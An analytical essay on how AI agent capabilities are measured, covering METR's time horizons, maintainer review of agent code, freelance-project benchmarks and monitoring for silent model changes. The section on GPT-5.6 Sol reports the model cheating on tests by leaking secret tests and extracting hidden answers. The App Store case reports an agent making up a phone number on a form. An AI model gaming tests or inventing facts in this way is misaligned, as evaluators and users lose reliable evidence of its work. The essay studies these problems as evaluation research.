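METR has human completion times for only five of the 31 long tasks and estimates the rest. It calculates that 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, so a task estimated at eight hours may well take between two and 32 hours. With errors that large, the tasks with the longest estimates are likely to be shorter than estimated. This would inflate the scores of the strongest models, which depend most on those tasks. METR's rough correction lowers Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, but the method is so uncertain that the true effect could be zero.

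Both problems arise because the work is expensive. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* criticised the small number of tasks, and one of the METR paper's authors replied that the team had made as few as it could while keeping acceptable margins of error. METR (2026), a January note by a main author of the paper, adds that the long-run growth rate is the important result and the exact horizon of any one model matters little. For Opus 4.5, the 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and the note's author had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. The tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, so misjudging some of their lengths by a factor of two or three barely changes the growth rate.

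This defence works for the seven-month doubling time. It is weaker for the 89-day one, which covers a shorter period and depends more on the long tasks. The January note includes a caveat from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that a consistent error in the estimates for long tasks would distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work because each is self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can mark. METR accepts this criticism and compares its two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project could do in two hours. An employee who knows the project would usually be faster and might finish the same task in one hour. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automated tests.

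Most of the tasks involve software, and horizons vary widely between fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other kinds of work. According to the January note, horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. If that ratio still held for Opus 4.6, its 12-hour horizon on software would correspond to between 7 and 18 minutes of work on screen. The ratio may have changed since 2025, but a company that wants an agent to fill in web forms can't rely on a horizon from programming tasks.

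Gary Marcus has objected to the 50% bar itself, which would be too low for work such as bookkeeping. METR agrees that a horizon of a given length doesn't mean users can hand over every shorter task. The January note puts the success rate needed for some jobs at 98% or more. METR reports the 50% point because it is the easiest to estimate accurately. Estimating a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, and the whole suite has only 228. The tasks would also have to be almost flawless, because if 2% were broken, no model could score above 98% and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

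METR expects horizons at high success rates to grow in the same way as those at 50% and 80%, which have followed similar trends. That may be right, but the current length of the 99% horizon is still uncertain. For Opus 4.5, extending METR's formula to 99% gives about seven seconds, and the half-life model gives about four minutes. Ord reports that a curve with a falling failure rate fits the data about as well as METR's, but gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long. Finding out which estimate is closest will require a large set of short, sound tasks. The 80% horizon is a compromise, but according to the January note it is not a fully independent measurement, because METR gets it from the same two-parameter curve as the 50% horizon.

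### GPT-5.6 Sol and the treatment of cheating

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol on the version 1.1 suite before the model's release. METR caught Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested in its standard harness. It counts a run as cheating if the agent exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

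The horizon depends almost entirely on what METR does with those runs.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The second interval extends to about five and a half years of full-time work, although the longest task in the suite takes less than 30 hours. The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. At a doubling time of 89 days, an increase that large would take more than 13 months.

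An invented example shows how much the rule for counting cheating matters. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at 16-hour tasks, passing four honestly, cheating on four and failing two. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% (four out of six) if those attempts are discarded, and 80% if cheating counts as success. If METR's curve has the same slope as Opus 4.5's, those rates imply horizons of about 8, 52 and 171 hours for the same ten attempts. Because the curve is so shallow, a modest change in the success rate on the longest tasks produces a huge change in the horizon.

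Each rule also rests on an assumption. METR's usual rule assumes that the agent could not do the task honestly, but it may have cheated because that was easier. Discarding the runs assumes that the agent would have done as well on the tasks where it cheated as on the rest, and doing so left METR with no data on several long tasks that mattered most to the estimate. Counting the runs as successes measures how well the agent gets past the grader.

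The first rule suits someone who wants to hand over work, because a cheated result is useless to her whatever the agent might have done instead. Under that rule, Sol did no better than Opus 4.6, which came out months earlier, though both margins of error are wide. Someone worried about what the model could do if it tried can't find out from any of the three figures. METR called none of them a robust measurement. It judged from Sol's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals on software and research tasks. It also thinks the wording of its prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so different instructions might have changed all three figures.

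### METR's tests since June

METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five difficult tasks over ten working days before the model's release in September. The tasks included a set of conceptual arguments and a limited-budget version of a popular contest in training a small language model quickly (METR, 2026). METR wanted to judge whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, which doesn't require a single time-horizon estimate.

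On 20 November, METR updated its wider results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which covers public models and abilities that could speed up AI research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities kept improving exponentially. The new tasks address part of the complaint about the old suite, though tasks of that length will be even harder to time.

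Models did worse on the open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. No program can grade a new research idea, so developers can't easily train models for such work by trial and error. Kapoor, from the Princeton reliability study, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results. The results support his side of the debate, but they cover only a few kinds of judgement and don't show how fast models are improving.

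### OpenAI's own research tasks

Records of real work are another way to check whether METR's horizons carry over. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, charts how often coding agents succeeded at jobs that the company's researchers gave them between January and July. An AI classifier judged each outcome, and OpenAI grouped the jobs by how long a person would probably take. OpenAI concluded that success rates generally rose in several of the groups.

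The technology writer Ramez Naam read the same chart less favourably. By his reading, the length of task that the agents completed 80% of the time stayed near 15 minutes from January to July. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published in November, he found that OpenAI's 80% horizon had grown far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict, and that data from Google also showed much shorter horizons on real work. He blames the messiness of real jobs, which benchmarks leave out because a program can't mark them, and credits METR with trying to fix this.

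Both readings of the chart can be right. Suppose the agents' 50% horizon doubles from two hours to four while their 80% horizon stays at 15 minutes. By METR's formula, success rises from 61% to 67% on one-hour jobs and from 39% to 50% on four-hour jobs. The success rate rises for every group of longer jobs, as OpenAI reported, but someone who needs four successes out of five still can't use the agents for jobs longer than 15 minutes.

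Comparing 15 minutes with METR's headline of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 exaggerates the gap, because the first is an 80% horizon and the second a 50% one. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was about 70 minutes, so the gap is nearer fivefold than fiftyfold. Even that comparison mixes two companies' models, and the measures differ in other ways:

- METR's agents work alone, while OpenAI's researchers could step in. More than half of the successful jobs in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one intervention, which makes OpenAI's agents look better than they would under METR's rules.
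- METR times people who are new to the project. If OpenAI's classifier had an experienced researcher in mind, it would give the same job a shorter time, which makes OpenAI's horizon look shorter.
- METR gives every model the same tasks, while OpenAI's researchers choose which jobs to hand over. OpenAI reports that they delegated longer and higher-level work as the year went on. If the 30-minute jobs of July were harder than those of January, a flat success rate would conceal an improvement.
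- OpenAI left out jobs whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine. These may be the messiest ones, and leaving them out could push the success rate up.

Some of these differences would widen the gap and others would narrow it, so its size is uncertain. Naam's comparison of growth rates avoids the differences that stay the same from month to month, such as how each measure times a task, but it is still affected by the change in what researchers delegate. The figures are evidence against reading METR's chart to mean that an agent with a horizon of several hours can take over several hours of a researcher's day. OpenAI more cautiously claims to have an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks of a few days under human direction, and it doesn't promise that the intern will succeed four times out of five.

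OpenAI could settle much of this by keeping a fixed sample of the jobs its researchers delegated in January, with the files as they were then, and running each new model on them without help. If the 80% horizon on those jobs still hadn't changed by the end of the year, harder requests could not be the reason.

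## Have people judge the finished work

Automatic tests check only what a program can mark, which may not be enough to show that an agent's work is usable. To find out how much the tests miss, METR and other groups have shown agents' finished work to people who know the field and asked whether they would accept it. Acceptance rates have mostly been far below test scores, and they have risen quickly in the one series that covers several generations of models in the same way. Judges can be too strict, though, and sometimes reject good work by people.

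### Code that passes its tests

In August 2025, METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, the JavaScript library stdlib-js and the Python testing tool hypothesis. Each task had taken the projects' developers between 20 minutes and four hours, and 1.3 hours on average. METR scored the agent's code with tests that the human author had written and the agent couldn't see. The agent passed 38% of the time, give or take 19 points.

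METR's staff then read 15 of the submissions, one per task, as if deciding whether to add them to the project. None was good enough to add without more work. The table shows how often each kind of fault occurred.

| Fault | 11 submissions that failed the tests | 4 submissions that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
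| Formatting errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems, such as code that is hard to read | 64% | 50% |

Only four submissions passed the tests, so each one counts for 25 percentage points in the last column. Even so, METR could infer little from a pass about anything except the main function, and one of the four had a fault in that function too.

A count of zero out of 15 understates how useful the agent was. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish the four submissions that passed, about a third of the time the work had taken from scratch. These are rough guesses by people who hadn't written the originals. Both projects also require thorough documentation and tests, so a small firm with looser standards might have accepted some of the code unchanged.

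### Developers with and without AI

The 18 tasks came from a randomised trial in which METR tested whether AI saves experienced developers time. In early 2025, 16 developers worked through 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random, for each task, whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer with it. They had expected to be 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed they had been 20% faster, so a user's own impression is a poor substitute for a measurement.

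An agent that often succeeds can still slow people down. Suppose a developer needs 60 minutes to make a change without an agent. With one, she spends 25 minutes writing instructions, waiting and reading the result, and if she can't use it, she makes the change by hand. If she can use one result in three, a change takes her 65 minutes on average (25 + 2/3 × 60). If she can use half of them, it takes 55. She breaks even when she can use 25/60, or about 42%, so a modest improvement in quality can be enough for the agent to start saving her time.

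METR's follow-up suggests that something like this happened as the tools improved. In February 2026 it estimated that developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI and that newly recruited ones took 4% less, although both margins of error included no change. METR didn't trust these figures because many developers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, probably the ones on which it helped most. METR thought AI was probably saving developers more time than it had a year earlier, but regarded its data as weak evidence of how much.

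### What maintainers would merge

*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (METR, 2026) reports how four open-source maintainers judged changes that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. Maintainers are the developers who decide which proposed changes (pull requests, or PRs) to accept, or merge, into a project. The four came from three of the benchmark's 12 projects, and those three cover 95 of its 500 tasks. They reviewed 296 changes by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and METR didn't tell them where any change came from.

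METR mixed in 47 changes that people had written and the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. To allow for this strictness, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% rate gets 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below test scores, compared with 35 points without it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject about half of the changes that pass the tests.

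Those two differences imply that the agents passed the tests about 58% of the time, and that maintainers would have accepted about 23% of their changes, or 33% after the adjustment. The adjustment is based on only 47 human changes, so the true acceptance rate for human changes could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. Across that range, the gap between the agents' test pass rate and their adjusted acceptance rate runs from about 16 to about 30 points.

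Other features of the study could have biased the results either way. Maintainers may have recognised some of the old human changes and approved them for that reason, which would make the agents look worse. METR may also have made the agents look better by deleting their leftover debugging files and asking the maintainers to overlook missing tests, a fault in all four passing submissions in its earlier study.

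METR also checked whether the tests had rejected valid work. It showed the maintainers 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found only one task where this had happened. That is a lower rate than OpenAI's audit implies, but with only 27 tasks METR could easily have missed most of the flawed tests.

Models changed in ways that the pass rate doesn't show. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, acceptance barely moved, but many code changes that would once have failed the tests now fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Claude models. It is less clear whether maintainers' acceptance is rising more slowly than test scores. Across all five models, acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly, but when METR counted only models that led the field on release, the difference was small and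 well within the margin of error.

METR doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after comments, and better instructions might prevent many of the complaints about style.

Maintainers wrote the marking criteria for FrontierCode, a benchmark used to test newer models. Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026), a post on a software vendor's blog, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 led the hardest part of the benchmark with 13.4% in June, and infers that maintainers would reject the other 86.6% of its changes. That inference goes too far, because the maintainers didn't necessarily read each change. GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%, but on the second version of the benchmark, so the two scores don't show how much acceptance has improved.

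### How to run a blind review

METR's design suits any company that wants to test an agent on its own work.

1. Collect jobs that people have finished and somebody has accepted, and that the agent can't look up. Give the agent the original instructions and files.
2. Put the human and agent versions into the same format, remove names and other clues, and shuffle them. Don't show a reviewer two versions of one job in the same batch.
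3. Send them to whoever would normally approve the work. Ask whether they would accept it, the main reason if not, and how long the repair would take.
4. Have a second person judge some of the same pieces independently, and look at how often the two agree about the pieces that one of them accepted.
5. Report the acceptance rate for human work beside the agent's, with the number of pieces behind each.

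If reviewers judge 50 pieces of work and accept half, the margin of error is about 14 points either way. Distinguishing an agent with a 50% acceptance rate from one with a 60% rate would take nearly 400 pieces from each. A small review can therefore show whether an agent is anywhere near good enough, but it can rarely show which of two good agents is better.

### Freelance projects

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* extends human judgement to work that has no tests. It describes 240 projects that freelancers had done for clients on Upwork, including 3D models, adverts, floor plans and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. For each project, three evaluators compare the agent's files with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good. Unlike METR's maintainers, they know which version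 the freelancer made.

The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index launched in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the results for newer models and the verdicts of an automated judge the Center built to see whether it could replace the human judges.

| Agent | Projects accepted by people | Share | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|---|
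| Manus, best at launch | 6 of 240 | 2.5% | Not given |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 of 240 | 4.2% | Not given separately |
| GPT-5.5 | 15 of 240 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20 of 240 | 8.3% | 18.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 38 of 240 | 15.8% | Not given |

An earlier score for Fable 5 was slightly higher, at 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that this score counted only the 218 projects evaluators had scored by then, and would have been 14.6% if all the others had failed.

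Better models account for only part of the rise since launch. The first agents had a budget of $30 per project. The latest had $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and up to 24 hours on a computer with more than 30 professional programs. A second agent also criticised each piece of work as a demanding client might, and the agent that produced it then revised it.

The published agreement rate between evaluators, 94.4%, is less informative because almost every project failed. Two evaluators who each passed 3% of projects at random would agree 94% of the time. The headline score depends on whether evaluators agree about the few successes. Most failures at launch were clear-cut, though, with 45.6% involving amateurish quality and 35.7% involving incomplete work, such as a video that stopped early.

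The Center had adjusted the automated judge so that it matched people's overall verdict on four earlier agents. It then gave GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 scores more than twice as high as people did. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it can help track progress, but its scores don't show how much work a client would accept. In one project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, while its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and agents still use 3D software badly.

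Project length affected agents' success less than it does in METR's tests. Agents did about as well on projects that had taken people a long time as on short ones, so the Center found that a time horizon describes these results poorly. Agents still could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing a piece of music, but they finished some jobs in minutes that take a person hours.

Cost is another reason for caution about the 15.8%. If Fable 5 used its full $150 limit on every project, each accepted project would cost about $950, while the freelancer's work cost $633 on average. The actual cost is lower because most projects finish under the limit, but someone also has to check the results to find the one in six that is good enough.

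### Scores on a checklist

Agents can meet most of the criteria for a task without producing work that is good enough to accept. Epoch AI has tested agents on tasks its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged them by the standards it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met about 65% of the criteria on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) covered a later round, in which none of the six models tested, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met Epoch's standard for an employee.

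An agent can meet most criteria on average and still fully complete very few tasks. If it had a 65% chance of meeting each of a task's eight criteria, independently of the rest, it would meet all eight only 3% of the time. Failures tend to cluster in practice, so the real share would usually be higher. On AA-Briefcase, a benchmark from June 2026, the leading model met every criterion on 3% of tasks. Its work on some of the other 97% may still be useful because, as on ShellBench, one missed criterion is enough to fail a task.

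Even if people accepted an agent's work on these tasks, that would not show that the agent could replace a worker, because most jobs also involve finding out what needs doing. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed the Remote Labor Index and two similar benchmarks. They expect progress on these benchmarks to come with gains in real usefulness, but point out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained.

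The trend looks more favourable when workers judge the output. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, collected over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI output on more than 6,000 text tasks from a US government list of occupations. They found mainly broad, continuous improvement and little sign of sudden jumps confined to a few kinds of task. This counts against the view that AI improves only at what developers train it for, at least in written work that a language model can attempt without other tools.

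### Research questions

Research is harder to judge because nobody knows the right answer in advance. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model for tables of data is given unfamiliar data. Claude had six days for each question, $3,000 for its own running costs, and access to rented graphics chips and the open web. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed Claude's papers as they would conference submissions.

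The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty machines and ran hundreds of experiments. The team stepped in only to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for more readable drafts. The reviewers thought the agents' first ideas were sensible and close to what they would have proposed themselves.

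The agents struggled when those ideas ran into difficulties. The agent working on tables tried six approaches and dropped all of them within 14 hours, with 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing, from small tests with artificial changes to the data, that no such detector would help. An AI reviewer repeatedly rejected its drafts, often for the reasons the human reviewer later gave, and the agent responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half their money unspent.

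Kirgis and colleagues repeated the table experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's harness. The agent used real data but spent its whole budget in just over two days, mostly on trying ideas, and again produced no new contribution. Because two models in two harnesses failed in similar ways, a fault in the software is a less likely explanation.

The evidence covers only two questions, and the reviewers had reasons to be hard on the papers. They knew that an AI had written them, had spent months on their own approaches, and are among the study's coauthors. Rabanser, a member of the study's core team, also co-wrote one of the original papers. The team acknowledges that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. No human paper went through the same review, so there is no human baseline like METR's 68%. A baseline matters because when NeurIPS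 had two committees judge the same submissions, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Still, scores of 1 and 2 are far from the borderline cases on which committees usually split.

Before the results came in, 12 collaborators predicted them. Their median estimate of the chance of a "weak accept" or better was 30%. Even these specialists underestimated the agents' engineering ability. Of the 11 who predicted whether the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix, nine said they would, but the agents didn't.

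### Long projects that held up

Agents have done better on long projects with a clear end point. Nicholas Carlini, an Anthropic researcher, had a team of Claude agents write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. It cost about $20,000 and could compile the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Enthusiasts saw months of expert work done in days, while critics judged it worse than what a competent compiler engineer would produce. Even if code like this works, other programmers may not be able to maintain it.

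Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue for studying such projects systematically in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*. An open-world evaluation gives an agent one or a few long, messy tasks, usually in a real setting with live services. People may help when the agent hits an obstacle unrelated to the skill being tested, and they judge the result mainly by reading the records of what the agent did.

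They argue that benchmarks can both overstate and understate what agents can do. A task precise enough for a program to grade is also precise enough for developers to train on, so a model can learn the test without the wider skill. But an agent that could do the job may score zero because a website requires proof that it is human. Benchmarks also need hundreds of cheap runs, which rules out spending $20,000 to see what an agent can do with enough time and money.

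For their first test, they asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent built a breathing-exercise app, wrote a privacy policy, filled in Apple's forms and submitted everything in about 45 minutes, for $25. Apple approved the app ten days later. Checking on Apple's decision during those ten days cost about $975 more, although the agent cut the hourly cost from $35 to $3 without prompting. People stepped in five times, but only once because of the agent's mistake, when it forgot where it had stored its login details.

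Apple approved the agent's app, so a benchmark would have recorded a pass. But the records showed that the agent had made up a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for one, and the app has a sound switch that does nothing. Acceptance depends on who is judging as well as on the work, and Apple's reviewers have a much lower bar than researchers do.

Judging a single run this way can't show how often an agent succeeds or which of two agents is better. Reading the records also takes time and expertise. The more people help the agent, the harder it is to tell how much of the result is its own work, so Kapoor and colleagues ask evaluators to write down every intervention and its cause, publish the records and report the cost.

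### More code, fewer extra releases

How much work reaches users is another sign of whether people accept it. In 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180% but had raised releases, the finished versions that developers publish, by only 30%. Downloads didn't rise to match. The 180% is the top of a range, so the typical gap is probably smaller, and activity can rise just because developers record their work in smaller pieces.

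Unreliable output could explain the gap between activity and releases. If each release needs the same amount of good code, 2.8 times the activity and 1.3 times the releases mean that activity was only 46% as productive as before. METR's findings make this plausible, since maintainers rejected about half the changes that passed the tests.

Delays elsewhere could explain it just as well, even if the code were perfect. Suppose writing code is 36% of the work behind a release, and design, review and testing are the rest. If developers write code 2.8 times as fast and everything else takes as long as before, a release takes 77% of the old time (0.64 + 0.36/2.8), which allows 30% more releases. The iPhone app is an extreme case because the agent took 45 minutes and Apple took ten days. Even a perfect agent that worked instantly would have published the app less than an hour sooner.

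The two explanations overlap, because checking unreliable code is one of the main jobs that slow a release. Better agents would shorten that check, but they wouldn't speed up Apple's queue. The downloads also suggest that writing software faster doesn't by itself give more people a reason to use it.

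## Test again months later

A company whose staff approve an agent's work in March will probably still be using the agent in September. By then, the developer may have changed the system sold under that name, customers may be asking for new things, and old test questions may have leaked onto the web. The agent may also be building on months of its own output, such as extending code it wrote in April. These changes need different tests. Repeating the March tasks in September checks for changes in the system, and newly written tasks check whether its skill carries over to current work. A long job with many stages checks whether the agent can build on its earlier work.

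### The system behind the name

Developers announce when they retire a model, but they often adjust one without notice. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing business software, gives the example of a travel assistant instructed to recommend non-stop flights first. After an unannounced update to the model, it sometimes fails to do so. Nothing crashes, so monitoring for errors and delays doesn't detect the problem, and customers are unhappy for weeks before anyone notices the pattern.

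A model's answers can get worse even when its weights stay the same, because the software that runs it can change. In August and early September 2025, three server faults made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that one of them sent short requests to machines set up for very long ones. That fault affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change to how Anthropic spread its traffic. Still, the programmer Willison (2025) notes that people who complain that a model has got worse are often wrong, and Anthropic has said that it doesn't change a model's weights without changing the version number.

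Ordinary tests can miss such a fault. An agent might normally complete 60% of its tasks, but only 30% when its requests go to the wrong machine. If 0.8% of requests are affected, its average falls to 59.8%, a drop too small for an ordinary benchmark to detect. If 16% are affected, it falls to 55.2%. But Anthropic's system tended to keep sending a user's follow-up messages to the same wrong machine, so in this example an unlucky user could have had a 30% success rate all afternoon. Anthropic adds that its evaluations were noisy and that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

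Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to its coding harness in spring 2026, while the models stayed the same.

| Dates in 2026 | Change to Claude Code | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Medium reasoning effort by default instead of high | Users found it less intelligent |
| 26 March to 10 April | A bug discarded earlier reasoning on every turn, once a session had been idle for an hour | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool |
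| 16 to 20 April | An instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100 | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

None of this affected the API, which other companies' software uses to access the same models. A researcher who tested Claude Opus 4.6 through the API in late March would have found nothing wrong. Anthropic had also tested the word limits for several weeks without finding a problem. It found the 3% drop only after the complaints, when it ran a broader set of evaluations and removed the instructions line by line.

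Users noticed sooner, and Fortune (2026) reports that a senior AI executive at AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Such complaints are a useful warning, but they don't identify the cause. When users of Codex complained in autumn 2025, OpenAI assigned a team to investigate, and OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) reports no single large cause. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug that could make the model switch languages mid-sentence affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Users had also started connecting more outside tools and letting more sessions run through compaction, and OpenAI's tests confirmed that results get worse with each compaction in a session.

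Outsiders can check for changes to a model service without relying on the supplier. A model gives every possible next token a probability, and some suppliers report the logarithms of the highest ones. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 model services from ten suppliers and recorded these logarithms for a one-token reply. Because the values vary slightly even when nothing has changed, the group compared each token's average over 24 requests with its average over the next 24, and flagged a change only when the difference was far outside the service's usual range.

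Over more than four months, the group found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 were on open models, which users might expect to be the most stable, and none were on OpenAI's 19 services. The overall rate was 0.86 changes per service per year. At that rate, about a third of services would change at least once between two tests six months apart.

A flagged change doesn't mean that the answers got worse, and one of the 37 was probably a superficial change to how the service displays tokens. The ten suppliers didn't include Anthropic or Google. Hourly checks of one service cost about $0.14 a year with this method, compared with $332 for repeating a set of multiple-choice questions. It therefore works well as an alarm, and an evaluator can rerun her real tasks when it flags a change. For services that don't report probabilities, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) proposes finding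 prompts whose answers shift sharply after a tiny change to the model, and then monitoring those prompts.

Repeating real tasks is expensive. One public tracker runs Claude Code on 50 SWE-bench tasks a day. On the forum Hacker News, someone who appears to be its maker said this costs $100 to $150 a day at API prices and that the daily margins of error are too large to be very useful. With 50 tasks and a 60% pass rate, the margin is about 14 points either way. In another Hacker News thread, a Claude Code team member thanked users for reporting a problem and confirmed a harness fault that lasted from 26 to 28 January 2026.

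Nobody outside the company can rerun a closed model after its developer retires it. If a paper reports that such a model passed 62% of tasks, and a reader later suspects that the harness was discarding the model's reasoning, she can test only the successor. The check is straightforward while a model is still on sale. CAIS, for example, validated its SWE-bench Pro set-up by reproducing OpenAI's published results for GPT-5.4. Evaluators can also save the files that agents produce. Terminal-Bench 3.0 does this so that its maintainers can regrade old work after they repair a test, but evaluators can't tell from saved files what the model would have done in a better harness. An open model is safer for comparisons over several years, provided the evaluator runs it on her own machines.

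### Old tasks and fresh ones

One defence against leaked answers is to use tasks newer than the model's training data, as OpenAI did when it rebuilt ExploitBench from recent vulnerabilities. The protection is temporary, because the next model may have been trained on those tasks.

Private tasks stay useful as tests for longer. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* describes DeepSWE, a set of 113 programming problems taken from private code, which Artificial Analysis now uses in place of SWE-bench Pro. Outsiders could look for faulty tasks in τ-bench, but they can't do that when the tasks are private. The tasks also don't stay completely secret, since an evaluator who tests a closed model has to send the questions to the developer's servers.

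A program can also generate new versions of a task, as Mirzadeh and colleagues did with school arithmetic. *Key Findings*, a page from Princeton's reliability group, recommends the same for agent benchmarks. The number of versions is unlimited, but they all test the same underlying skill, and a developer who knows the template can train for it.

Terminal-Bench published results for the same models on an older and a newer set of tasks, versions 2.1 and 3.0.

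| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| Grok 4.5 | 79.3% | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 78.4% | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.7% | 14.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.6% | 14.6% |

Every model lost between 50 and 62 points, but the team made version 3.0 harder on purpose, so the losses don't show how much of the old scores came from familiarity. As on ExploitBench, though, the strongest model's lead grew on the new tasks. Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 by 4.9 points on version 2.1 and by 12.7 on version 3.0. Scores on the new version are already rising. *Agentic Coding Leaderboards*, published by Snorkel AI, which supplies AI training data, lists Claude Opus 5 at 42.7%.

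An older model can help show whether a newer one scores lower on fresh tasks because they are harder or because it had seen the old ones. For example, an older model whose training data ends in 2023 might score 50% on a set of tasks from 2024 and 40% on a fresh set from autumn 2026. It has seen neither set, so its drop reflects the extra difficulty of the fresh tasks. A newer model that could have seen the 2024 tasks might score 80% on them and 60% on the fresh ones. On the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI uses for its index, the extra difficulty should lower the newer model's score only to about 73%. Familiarity with the old tasks is the most likely reason for the other 13 points. The calculation only works if the older model is still available.

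The agent's working conditions also change. If a refund test keeps the company's policy from March, its scores stay comparable, but by September it may be testing rules the company has dropped. An evaluator should keep the March version for comparison and write fresh tasks under the current policy.

### Building on earlier work

Most benchmarks give the agent a clean start on every task, but programmers usually have to work with existing code. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* page describes a test in which an agent extends a program as the requirements change. The test has 36 problems and 196 checkpoints, or about five per problem. The leaderboard's three pass rates convert to these numbers of checkpoints.

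| Agent, both in Codex | Core solve | Iso solve | Strict solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 139 | 63 | 28 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 136 | 62 | 32 |

It seems that core solve covers a stage's main function, iso solve covers everything the stage asks for, and strict solve also covers the features from earlier stages. If so, only about half of the stages that met their own requirements also kept the earlier features working. The code may get steadily worse, but a single early mistake that the agent never fixes could also explain the gap, because it would count against every later stage.

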